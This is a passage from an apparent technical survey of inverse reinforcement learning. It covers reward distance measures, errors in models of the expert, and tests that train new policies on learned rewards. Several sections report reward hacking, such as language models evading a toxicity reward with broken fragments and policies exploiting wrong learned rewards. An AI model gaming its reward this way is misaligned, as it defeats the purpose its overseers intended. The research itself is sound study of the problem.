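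Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds in this example because it includes the size of the reward, ‖R₁‖₂, which is very large here. Skalse and colleagues object that users want to know what fraction of the possible gain they lose. Their Theorem 4 shows that EPIC gives no upper bound on that fraction in any environment.

EPIC distance does not give a lower bound on regret, because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank policies alike under all dynamics. This happens in the example from an earlier section, where one rewarded action gives 1 or 0.5 depending on where it leads and the second reward swaps the amounts. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and all policies are equally good. STARC gets its lower bound by measuring distance in one environment.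 This helps when the user knows where the reward will be used, and Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with that environment's dynamics. If the user does not know, a small STARC distance in the training environment does not rule out high regret elsewhere, as the zero in the table shows.

Skalse and colleagues also measured how well the distances predict regret in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, counting only the regret of optimal policies. With the Euclidean norm, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Using sums of absolute values instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Some other choices of norm did much worse, and one pair, both based on the largest single entry, reduced the correlation of the EPIC version to 0.052.

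In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be inaccurate. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is zero. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but an error of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2 leaves the estimate of little use in a regret bound.

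### When only some steps are available

Researchers sometimes know the rewards only for a limited set of recorded steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC becomes unreliable in this case. In an example with eight states, they shaped a constant reward in 1,000 random ways and computed the canonical reward of one step each time. With every step in the sample, the result was always the same. With about a third of the steps missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36. The usual estimate adds up only the available rewards but divides by the number a complete sample would contain, so shaping no longer cancels.

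Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four averages to the canonical form. Two of these pair states with their own successors. The other two also use steps that the data may lack, but they include all the steps in the first two, so the sample is likely to contain at least some of them. On 20 by 20 grids with moves only between adjacent cells, SRRD identified shaped versions of the same reward much more reliably than EPIC or DARD, and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward, with data from games, robots and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. These experiments test whether a distance can be used to identify equivalent rewards and distinguish agents, which is easier than predicting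 regret. SRRD does not remove successor-state redistribution, but it avoids computing value functions, which Nyanhongo and colleagues think takes too much computation for a method meant to replace training.

### Low error and high regret

The Mirage reward shows how a distance that depends on data can mislead. When EPIC used coverage from an expert, who never goes near the mirage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, lower than that of any learned reward. But a policy trained on Mirage went to the wrong place and did about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward.

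In the fork, a learned reward can have an average error as close to zero as we like and still lead to the largest possible regret. Suppose the data come from a policy that takes action 2 in a fraction q of its runs, and each run supplies two steps, one out of S and one out of A or B. The learned reward is correct except that it pays 1 for taking action 2. Its average error per recorded step is q/2, which is 0.005 if q is 1%. A program that optimises this reward takes action 2 every time, because 1 is more than 0.9, and so has the largest possible regret. Reducing q lowers the error without changing the regret.

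If the data distribution is fixed and includes every possible step, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. Let p be the smallest share of the data that any possible step has, and ε the average absolute error. The error on a single step is then at most ε/p, so the learned return of any policy is off by at most ε / (p(1 − γ)). The program may overestimate its own policy by this much and underestimate the best one by as much, which gives

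regret ≤ 2ε / (p(1 − γ))

In the fork, an average error below 0.45q cannot make action 2 look better. This threshold is 0.0045 when q is 1% and 0.000045 when q is 0.01%. A researcher who finds an error of 0.001 on held-out data therefore cannot tell whether the reward is safe without knowing how often the data contain the steps an optimised policy might take. Skalse and colleagues note that optimisation itself changes which steps occur.

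A common safeguard is to penalise the program for departing from the policy that collected the data. With a penalty of 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies differ, the best policy in S is

π(a | S) ∝ π_data(a | S) exp(β Q(S, a))

With β = 1 and q = 1%, the faulty reward now raises the probability of action 2 only from 1% to 1.1%, and the regret is about 0.01. But a larger error can overcome the penalty. The program takes action 2 half the time if the learned reward for it is 0.9 + log((1 − q)/q), which is about 5.5 for q = 1% and 10.1 for q = 0.01%. This reward grows slowly as q shrinks, while the share of the data it affects shrinks in proportion to q, so the average error falls from 0.027 to 0.0005. The penalty raises the average error needed to do harm, but we can still make that error as small as we like by choosing a data distribution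 with a small enough q.

Capping the rewards solves this problem. If learned rewards must lie between 0 and 1, action 2 can look better by at most 1.9, and with q = 1% the program takes it at most about 6% of the time. However, the penalty also makes a program with the correct reward perform worse. If the data come from a policy that chooses each action in S half the time, a program with the true reward takes action 1 only 71% of the time and has a regret of 0.26.

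### The need for a trusted reward

All of these distances compare a learned reward with the true one, which an observer of a human expert doesn't have. In a benchmark, researchers can usually make this comparison directly. When they can't, Gleave and colleagues suggest, the benchmark's creators could train a stand-in on a large set of human data, and researchers could compare rewards learned from other or smaller data sets with it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. Establishing ε still requires access to the true reward on enough steps.

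The true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, so Gleave and colleagues propose grouping the rewards that different methods learn, because large groups are more likely to be correct. This is weak evidence when the methods learn from the same demonstrations. In the original fork, ten methods could all learn to reward action 1 because the data don't rule it out. Theorists can avoid needing to know the true reward by letting it be any reward and proving how far from it the learned reward can be, for example when a method assumes the wrong model of the expert.

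## When the model of the expert is wrong

Some mistakes in the expert model do no harm. Suppose the expert in the fork has β = 1 and takes action 1 in 71.1% of visits, but the observer believes that β is 2. From the log odds of 0.9, the observer infers a value gap of 0.45 instead of 0.9. The inferred reward is half the size of the true one, but a program that optimises it still takes action 1.

As before, the scale matters only when someone adds another reward of known size. With a subsidy of 0.5 for action 2, action 1 is still better by 0.4, and the expert takes it about 60% of the time. The observer calculates that action 1 is now worse by 0.05 and predicts that the expert will take it 47.5% of the time. A program that optimises the learned reward plus the subsidy switches to action 2 and loses 0.4.

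### A wrong discount factor

Now suppose the observer knows β but believes that the expert's discount factor is 0.8 when it is really 0.9. The observer looks for rewards that satisfy

R(S, 1) + 0.8 R(A) − R(S, 2) − 0.8 R(B) = 0.9

The table shows three solutions, with all other rewards at 0.

| Learned reward | Value gap at γ = 0.8 | Value gap at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for taking action 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
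| 1.125 for leaving A | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 8.9 for taking action 1, −10 for leaving A | 0.9 | −0.1 |

With the expert's real discount factor, the reward in the last row makes action 2 better, which reverses the ranking of all policies. This reward is a shaped version of the one in the first row, with Φ(A) = 10. Shaping at γ = 0.8 adds 8 to the reward for entering A and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts the later loss of 10 to 9, so the gain of 8 does not offset it.

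A program that also plans with γ = 0.8 still takes action 1. In any environment, if the expert is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, the learned reward and the wrong discount factor together reproduce the expert's best actions there. The harm comes from using the reward with a different discount factor or in a different environment. For example, the reward of 1.125 overvalues A by an eighth, so a program would choose A over a new branch with a known reward of 1.05.

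A model of a human expert is likely to get discounting wrong, because people may not have a fixed discount factor. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) notes that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. An agent that maximises an ordinary discounted sum of rewards never reverses its preference in this way.

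### Which errors each model tolerates

In their 2022 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the observer's model of the expert are harmless. The observer assumes a model f, but the expert really follows a rule g. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R' for which f(R') = g(R⋆), where R⋆ is the true reward. The error is harmless if every such R' is equivalent to R⋆. They use two standards of equivalence: having the same optimal policies and ranking all policies the same way.

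| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and exactly the optimal ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong β, and others that have no simple description | a wrong β |

The optimal model fails in the fork if the expert makes a single mistake. An observer who assumes that the expert takes only optimal actions, and sees the expert take both actions, has to conclude that the two are equally good. A program that optimises the resulting reward may always take action 2.

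The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. In the fork with three branches, actions 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0. An expert who takes action 1 80% of the time and each of the others 10% is not Boltzmann-rational, because the expert makes the small mistake as often as the large one. An observer who assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that actions 2 and 3 are both worse than action 1 by log 8, or about 2.1. The observer identifies the best action correctly but cannot tell that action 2 is better than action 3.

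Using the Boltzmann model for a maximum causal entropy expert can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10 for one exit from A, the expert took action 2 about 54% of the time, although action 1 was better by 0.45. An observer who assumes this expert is Boltzmann-rational infers that action 2 is better by 0.17, and a program that therefore chooses action 2 loses 0.45.

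None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove the same of any model in which shaping and successor-state redistribution leave the expert's behaviour unchanged, provided that actions affect the next state. Most plausible models have this invariance, so a more realistic theory of human choice would probably not remove the problem.

To see the effect of wrong dynamics, consider a grid with a slippery floor, an example that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use. An agent that tries to go right ends up moving straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. Here are two rewards that we can construct for this grid:

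| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Either diagonal to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Either diagonal to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An expert therefore behaves the same way under either reward. An observer who wrongly believes that the floor is firm sees the expert heading right and concludes that it likes moving straight right. If the expert has the second reward, a program that uses this conclusion on a firm floor goes in the wrong direction.

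Prior knowledge about the reward can make some errors in the model of the expert harmless. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong discount factor does not matter. But the observer has to be right that only one transition is rewarded.

### When small errors are enough

A standard that counts two rewards as either equivalent or not cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct optimal policies. In their 2024 paper, they measure the error with a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means the two rewards rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and 0.5 is typical of unrelated rewards. They prove that for any error in the discount factor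 or the dynamics, however small, there are a true reward and a learned reward that fit the same behaviour but are at least about 0.5 apart.

The fork shows why the size of the error doesn't matter. If the observer assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, a reward of 89.9 for taking action 1 and −100 for leaving A still fits the expert's behaviour but makes action 2 better by 0.1 at the real discount factor. An error ten times smaller still allows misleading rewards, but they have to be about ten times larger.

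As with small changes in the dynamics, capping the rewards limits the effect of an error in the discount factor. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 changes the value gap in the fork by at most 0.02, so the ranking can reverse only if the expert was almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem is a worst-case result and describe how to make it probabilistic. If the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of plausible rewards, the algorithm chooses only from that set, and the model tolerates the error within the set, then the learned reward is accurate with at least 95% probability.

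Small errors in the observed policy cause a similar problem. With β = 1, an expert that gets 0.01 for leaving A takes action 1 in 50.2% of visits, and an expert that loses 0.01 takes it in 49.8%. The two policies are almost the same, but the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate do not find this example very worrying, since rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but they prove that the problem remains even if every reward must have a certain size. A reward can get most of its size from shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, and contain only a tiny preference between actions.

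In the fork, the wrong conclusion about an almost indifferent expert leads to a loss of at most 0.009, although no policy there can lose more than that. The loss can be much larger in another environment, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example.

Experiments support a less pessimistic view than the worst-case theorems. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) tested a range of human biases. According to Skalse and Abate, it confirmed that a wrong expert model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that a more accurate model reduces these errors. The theorems show that this improvement is not guaranteed, but they do not show that it is rare.

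### Separating preferences from planning

If every fixed model of the expert is wrong, an obvious remedy is to learn the model together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot support this. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. The argument has four premises:

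1. Behaviour constrains only the combination of planner and reward. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns π.
2. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself, because running the planner on the reward produces π. Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes something.
3. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. A short program can turn π into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
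4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is.

A preference for simple explanations, often called Occam's razor, therefore favours the absurd pairs over the reasonable one. The negative of a reasonable pair combines the reward −R with a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before it plans. Simplicity can't be used to distinguish the two pairs either, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program.

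The table applies this to an expert that always takes action 1 in the fork. The last two columns give the regret of a program that optimises the inferred reward, if the true reward is 1 for leaving A.

| Planner | Reward | Regret in the fork | Regret in the swapped fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy | 1 for leaving A | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the worst policy | −1 for leaving A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
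| Takes action 1 whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | up to 0.9 | up to 0.9 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking action 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity affects performance. Negating a reward R reverses its ranking of policies, so the best policy becomes the worst. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because an agent that chooses the best policy for R behaves the same in every environment as one that chooses the worst policy for −R.

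Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how much an observer can lose. If any reward could be the true one, then every policy has, under some reward, at least half the largest possible regret. In the fork, a program that cannot determine whether leaving A is worth 1 or −1 can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.45 in either case.

The weakest premise is the fourth, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture. They support it with examples of how much detail a full account of human bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to reproduce such differences. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what counts as a bias,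 so the observed policy is not enough to determine which pair of planner and reward is reasonable.

The sign problem does not need the fourth premise, but it does depend on how we use simplicity. A Bayesian who halves the prior probability for each extra bit of program would give a pair that needs ten extra bits a prior about a thousand times lower. That could be enough to reject the negative pair if the reasonable one were shorter. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and we can't use behaviour to choose between languages.

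The argument doesn't affect a program that only copies the expert, since all the pairs predict the same behaviour. It also doesn't refute the theorems about optimal or softmax experts, which exclude the negative pair by assumption, but it shows that the assumption is necessary.

### Stating the assumptions

To make it possible to infer preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People regularly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the argument applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Researchers can write down and examine these shared assumptions, though agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

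Even a weak assumption about the expert can be enough to show which action is better. If the observer of the fork assumes only that the expert takes the better action more than half the time, then action 1 must be better for an expert that takes it in 71.1% of visits. This rules out the negative reward but doesn't determine how much better action 1 is. The inference fails if a systematic bias makes the expert prefer the worse action.

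A bias can even be useful if the observer knows what it is. *Human irrationality* gives an example with two rewards close to a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming rationality. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A program that acted on this conclusion could delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

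### Learning the expert's biases

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the expert's planner from data with few assumptions. They assumed that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the expert's reward is known in some of the environments. The program learns the planner there, then uses it to infer the rewards in the other environments. The second was that the expert is close to optimal, with none of the rewards known. In this case, the program trains its planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the expert's behavior.

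The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated Bellman updates that compute optimal values. The environments were random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised cells, where moves sometimes went sideways. There were six simulated experts. One was optimal, two discounted the future in the inconsistent way described above, one could not see distant rewards, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated this. Each also had a noisy version. The program received 8,000 policies from each expert, and in the variant of the method with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with the reward.

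The table gives the true return of an optimal plan for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible return. The figures for the two groups average the results Shah and colleagues report for each expert.

| Method | Six experts without noise | Six noisy experts | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal expert | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann expert | 75 | 85 | 80 |
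| Planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Planner learned without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, expert assumed near-optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Averaged over all twelve experts, both learned planners did better than the fixed, exact planner. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit, because with an optimal expert the exact planner earned 98% and the learned planners earned less than 90%. That comparison favours the exact planner, which was built for optimal experts and did much worse with most of the noisy ones. The results suggest that an exact planner is better if the observer's model of the expert is roughly right, and that a learned one is safer if the model may be badly wrong.

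The 3% score is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the near-optimal start, the program has no way to determine whether the expert seeks rewards or avoids them. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. With an optimal expert, it predicted 72% of the actions correctly in new grids where only the walls had moved, compared with 62% and 64% for the two successful versions. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a program has separated the reward from the planner correctly.

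The experiment does not show whether the approach works for people. The approach assumes that an expert has the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different problems.

### Limiting the expert's mistakes

An observer who cannot describe the expert's biases may still be able to limit how much they cost. Rob-ReL, the 2025 algorithm of Lazzati and Metelli, accepts such a limit in place of an exact model. Suppose the expert always takes action 1 in the fork, and the observer assumes only that its regret is at most ξ. With d for R(S, 1) − R(S, 2) and e for R(A) − R(B), as before, the inequality for an optimal expert becomes

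d + 0.9e ≥ −ξ

A program that always takes action 1 in the original fork now loses at most ξ. More generally, a program that matches the expert's return to within ε has regret of at most ε + ξ, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the expert's mistakes.

Errors in the model of the expert do more harm under transfer. With all rewards between 0 and 1, demonstrations from an optimal expert in the original fork reduced the worst-case loss in the swapped fork from 0.95 to 0.92. If the expert's regret may be as high as 0.1, the rewards d = −1 and e = 1 also fit the demonstrations, and action 2 could be better by 1.9 in the swapped fork. Action 1 could also be better by 1.9, so the worst-case loss is 0.95, the same as without demonstrations.

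## Testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it

The theorems about wrong expert models describe worst cases. A researcher who knows the true reward, and wants to know how good one particular learned reward is, can use the learned reward and look at the result. The retraining test has four steps:

1. Learn a reward as usual, then freeze it so that no further data can correct it.
2. Train a new policy on the frozen reward from a random starting point.
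3. Score the new policy by the true reward.
4. Repeat with other random starting points, and compare the scores with those of policies that the same algorithm trains on the true reward.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because a low score can come from the training rather than the reward, as it did with the unshaped true reward in Bouncing Balls.

### Why the original policy is weak evidence

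Many algorithms train a policy while they learn the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies mostly scored this original policy. The policy's success is weak evidence about the reward because the two adapt to each other. The policy follows the current reward, and the algorithm corrects the reward with data from the current policy. Once the policy stops visiting a state, the algorithm gets no new data about the reward there.

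Suppose an algorithm in the fork has learned a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B, and its policy has settled on action 1. All new data come from S and A. If the learned reward is a neural network, further updates can change its output for B as a side effect, say from 0 to 2. The original policy no longer tries action 2, so it still gets the full 0.9. A new policy trained on the learned reward tries both actions, finds a higher reward at B, and settles on action 2, which gives it the largest possible regret.

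A user who only needs to act in the training environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method learns a policy, not a reward. A user who later wants to train a different kind of policy, or use a stronger algorithm, needs a reward that works by itself. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for language-model reasoning, also points out that if the expert reasons at unnecessary length, the user can add a length penalty to the learned reward and train a more concise model.

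### Rewards from an adversarial discriminator

Adversarial imitation is an extreme case. Ho and Ermon's discriminator compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's, so its ideal output depends on both occupancy measures:

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

The learner's reward log D − log(1 − D) equals log(ρ_E / ρ_π), which is positive where the expert spends more time than the learner and negative where the expert spends less. The table shows these rewards in the fork for an expert that takes action 1 in 71.1% of visits. The steps out of A and B get the same rewards as the actions that lead to those states.

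| Learner takes action 1 | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Best policy for the frozen reward | Its regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | −0.55 | always action 1 | 0 |
| 71.1% | 0 | 0 | any | up to 0.9 |
| 90% | −0.24 | 1.06 | always action 2 | 0.9 |

At convergence (middle row), the discriminator no longer separates the expert from the learner, and the frozen reward contains no information. If the learner has overshot (last row), the reward pushes it back towards the expert's mix of actions. This is the right correction for that learner, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward goes to B every time.

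AIRL avoids this problem in theory by including the learner's policy in the formula for the discriminator. But in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, new policies trained on AIRL rewards did far worse than those trained on the true reward.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) still uses a discriminator, which separates human demonstrations from a language model's own responses using a small set of features. The resulting reward improved the model in adversarial training, where the reward and policy again change together. It also helped to choose the best of several responses, which is closer to a test of the reward alone. However, choosing among an existing model's responses tests a reward less severely than training a new policy to maximise it.

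### Longer training and worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues tested rewards learned from preference comparisons, not from demonstrations. In each round, the current policy produces short segments of behaviour, and a simulated person compares random pairs of them using the true reward, with Boltzmann noise. The algorithm then fits a neural-network reward to the comparisons and trains the policy further on that reward.

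McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. They varied only how long the original policy trained, with totals such as one million or eight million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward, which gave 50 retrained policies.

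As the budget grew, the original policies earned more true reward, but the retrained policies earned less. Someone who scored only the original policies would therefore have chosen a larger budget and ended up with a worse learned reward.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the comparisons. In an example with a budget of one million steps, the segments ranged from poor to good behaviour. With eight million steps, most segments showed behaviour that was already good, so the reward had little data on how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts with bad behaviour, so it needs a reward that can guide this improvement. The explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

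The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. Training the original policy for longer did not noticeably harm the retrained policies, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy in such a small environment either finds the optimum or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

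### Averaging several rewards

A second experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so there was little data on the outside room. The neural network sometimes assigned higher rewards to the outside room than to anywhere in the inside room. With a single network, some retrained policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

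McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. The policy trained on the average of their normalised outputs. Over 20 random seeds, every retrained policy now did at least as well as its original policy. The original policies did about as well with one network as with five, so the benefit would not have shown in their scores.

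Averaging helps because the networks make different errors where they have no data. Suppose the learned reward for leaving A in the fork is correct, and the one for leaving B has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Action 2 looks better if the error exceeds 1, which happens with probability 16%. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and this probability to 1.3%.

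A larger environment offers more chances for a harmful error. With 100 unvisited states like B, the probability that at least one average exceeds 1 is about 72%. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all five networks share, and they are likely to share errors if they have the same structure and learn from nearly the same data. McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and shorter training may not solve the problem in larger tasks.

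### What carries over to demonstrations

These numbers do not transfer directly to inverse reinforcement learning, but a reward learned from an expert's demonstrations can also be wrong where the data are thin. A good expert rarely shows bad behaviour or how to recover from it, so demonstrations may resemble the comparisons from the eight-million-step run. Adversarial methods contrast the demonstrations with the learner's early, poor behaviour, which may help if the discriminator retains what it learned from that behaviour.

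This test is older than the fragility study. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used both demonstrations and preference feedback to train programs to play video games. They also froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them. They found persistent reward hacking, in which a policy collects a high learned reward without doing the task, only when the preference feedback was frozen, and concluded that continuing feedback from people prevents the problem in these games. Such feedback can correct an error as soon as the policy starts to exploit it, but it does not make the learned reward safe to reuse later without feedback.

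Some results for rewards learned from demonstrations are better. McKinney and colleagues report on f-IRL, a method by Ni and colleagues (2020) that adjusts the reward to bring the learner's distribution over states closer to the expert's. In their retraining tests, new policies matched the expert's performance. An algorithm that trains a policy alongside the reward can therefore still produce a reusable reward. Wang and colleagues (2019) avoid adapting the reward and policy to each other by estimating the expert's distribution from the demonstrations alone. Their reward can still be wrong in states that the expert never visited.

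*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also computes the reward only at the end. It reports the best or nearly the best final performance in most of its tasks, which include mazes and a simulated kitchen robot. For two harder tasks, including one with a simulated hand, it tests only whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. This is weaker evidence because, as the two-room experiment shows, a reward can rank familiar behaviour correctly and still lead a new policy to the wrong room.

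### Repairing a reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a human-written reward and learns a correction to it. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preferences between this policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. It keeps the correction small where the written reward already agrees with the preferences, and otherwise tends to lower the reward of the less preferred trajectory.

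The tests used tasks where the written reward leads to clearly bad behaviour. In a traffic simulation, rewarding average speed makes automated cars block a highway entrance so no one can merge. In a pandemic simulation, the written reward omits the political downsides of lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict rules even when infections are low. In a simulation of diabetes care, the written reward gives more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health.

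Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so that reward never ranks its trajectories below the reference policy's. The proof assumes that a person has compared every pair of trajectories from the two policies without error and that the repaired reward agrees with all the comparisons, but the experiments used noisy preferences. The guarantee also covers only a policy whose behaviour the person has already judged, and a newly trained policy may behave differently.

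Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore ran the retraining test in these three simulations, with three random seeds. After the same number of training steps as in the repair, the new policies were close to optimal in all three simulations. When training continued, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in diabetes care.

They recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible advice for someone who has to use such a reward, but it means the user must also get the amount of training right. A more efficient algorithm might reach the harmful behaviour within the recommended number of steps.

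### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have also inferred rewards from the responses of language models. They train the expert model by reinforcement learning on a known reward, so they can check the result. The new policy starts from the model as it was before that training, rather than from random behaviour. It already writes fluent text, which makes the test easier than in HalfCheetah.

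In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward for avoiding toxic language. They then inferred a reward that separates a trained model's responses from toxic ones by a wide margin, and trained new models on it. They also trained models on "poor" rewards, inferred from models whose original training had gone badly. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on a standard set of prompts. The figures for trained models are averages over 15 seeds.

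| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| True reward | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| Good inferred reward | 6.2 | 22.3 |
| Poor inferred reward | 16.5 | 23.6 |

In the smaller model, the good reward worked about as well as the true one, and the poor reward made the model more toxic than before. The larger model's results are less informative because even the true reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, with a spread of 1.2 points.

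A toxicity score can also miss other damage. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards from pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. They split the pairs into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the average reward from each round.

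The reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by breaking off or producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was higher than with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the responses were fluent and toxicity, averaged over five runs, fell about as much as with the true reward.

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower distribution over rewards. With exact Bayesian inference, dividing the same pairs into rounds would not change the final distribution, so the benefit must come from the additional pairs or from the approximation they used. In a separate comparison, a reward from a single round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly and one from five rounds ranked 75.2%. Accuracy on pairs was therefore a poor predictor of which reward would work for training a new policy.

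Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *IR³*. They started from Llama-2-7B and trained experts on five known reward models. To infer each reward, they trained a network to pick out the expert's response from a set that also contained four responses by the starting model. They then trained a new policy on each inferred reward, using the same starting model and settings. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the new policy's response to the expert's, so 50% would mean that GPT-4 favored neither policy overall.

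| True reward model | Rank correlation of inferred and true reward | True reward lost after retraining | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
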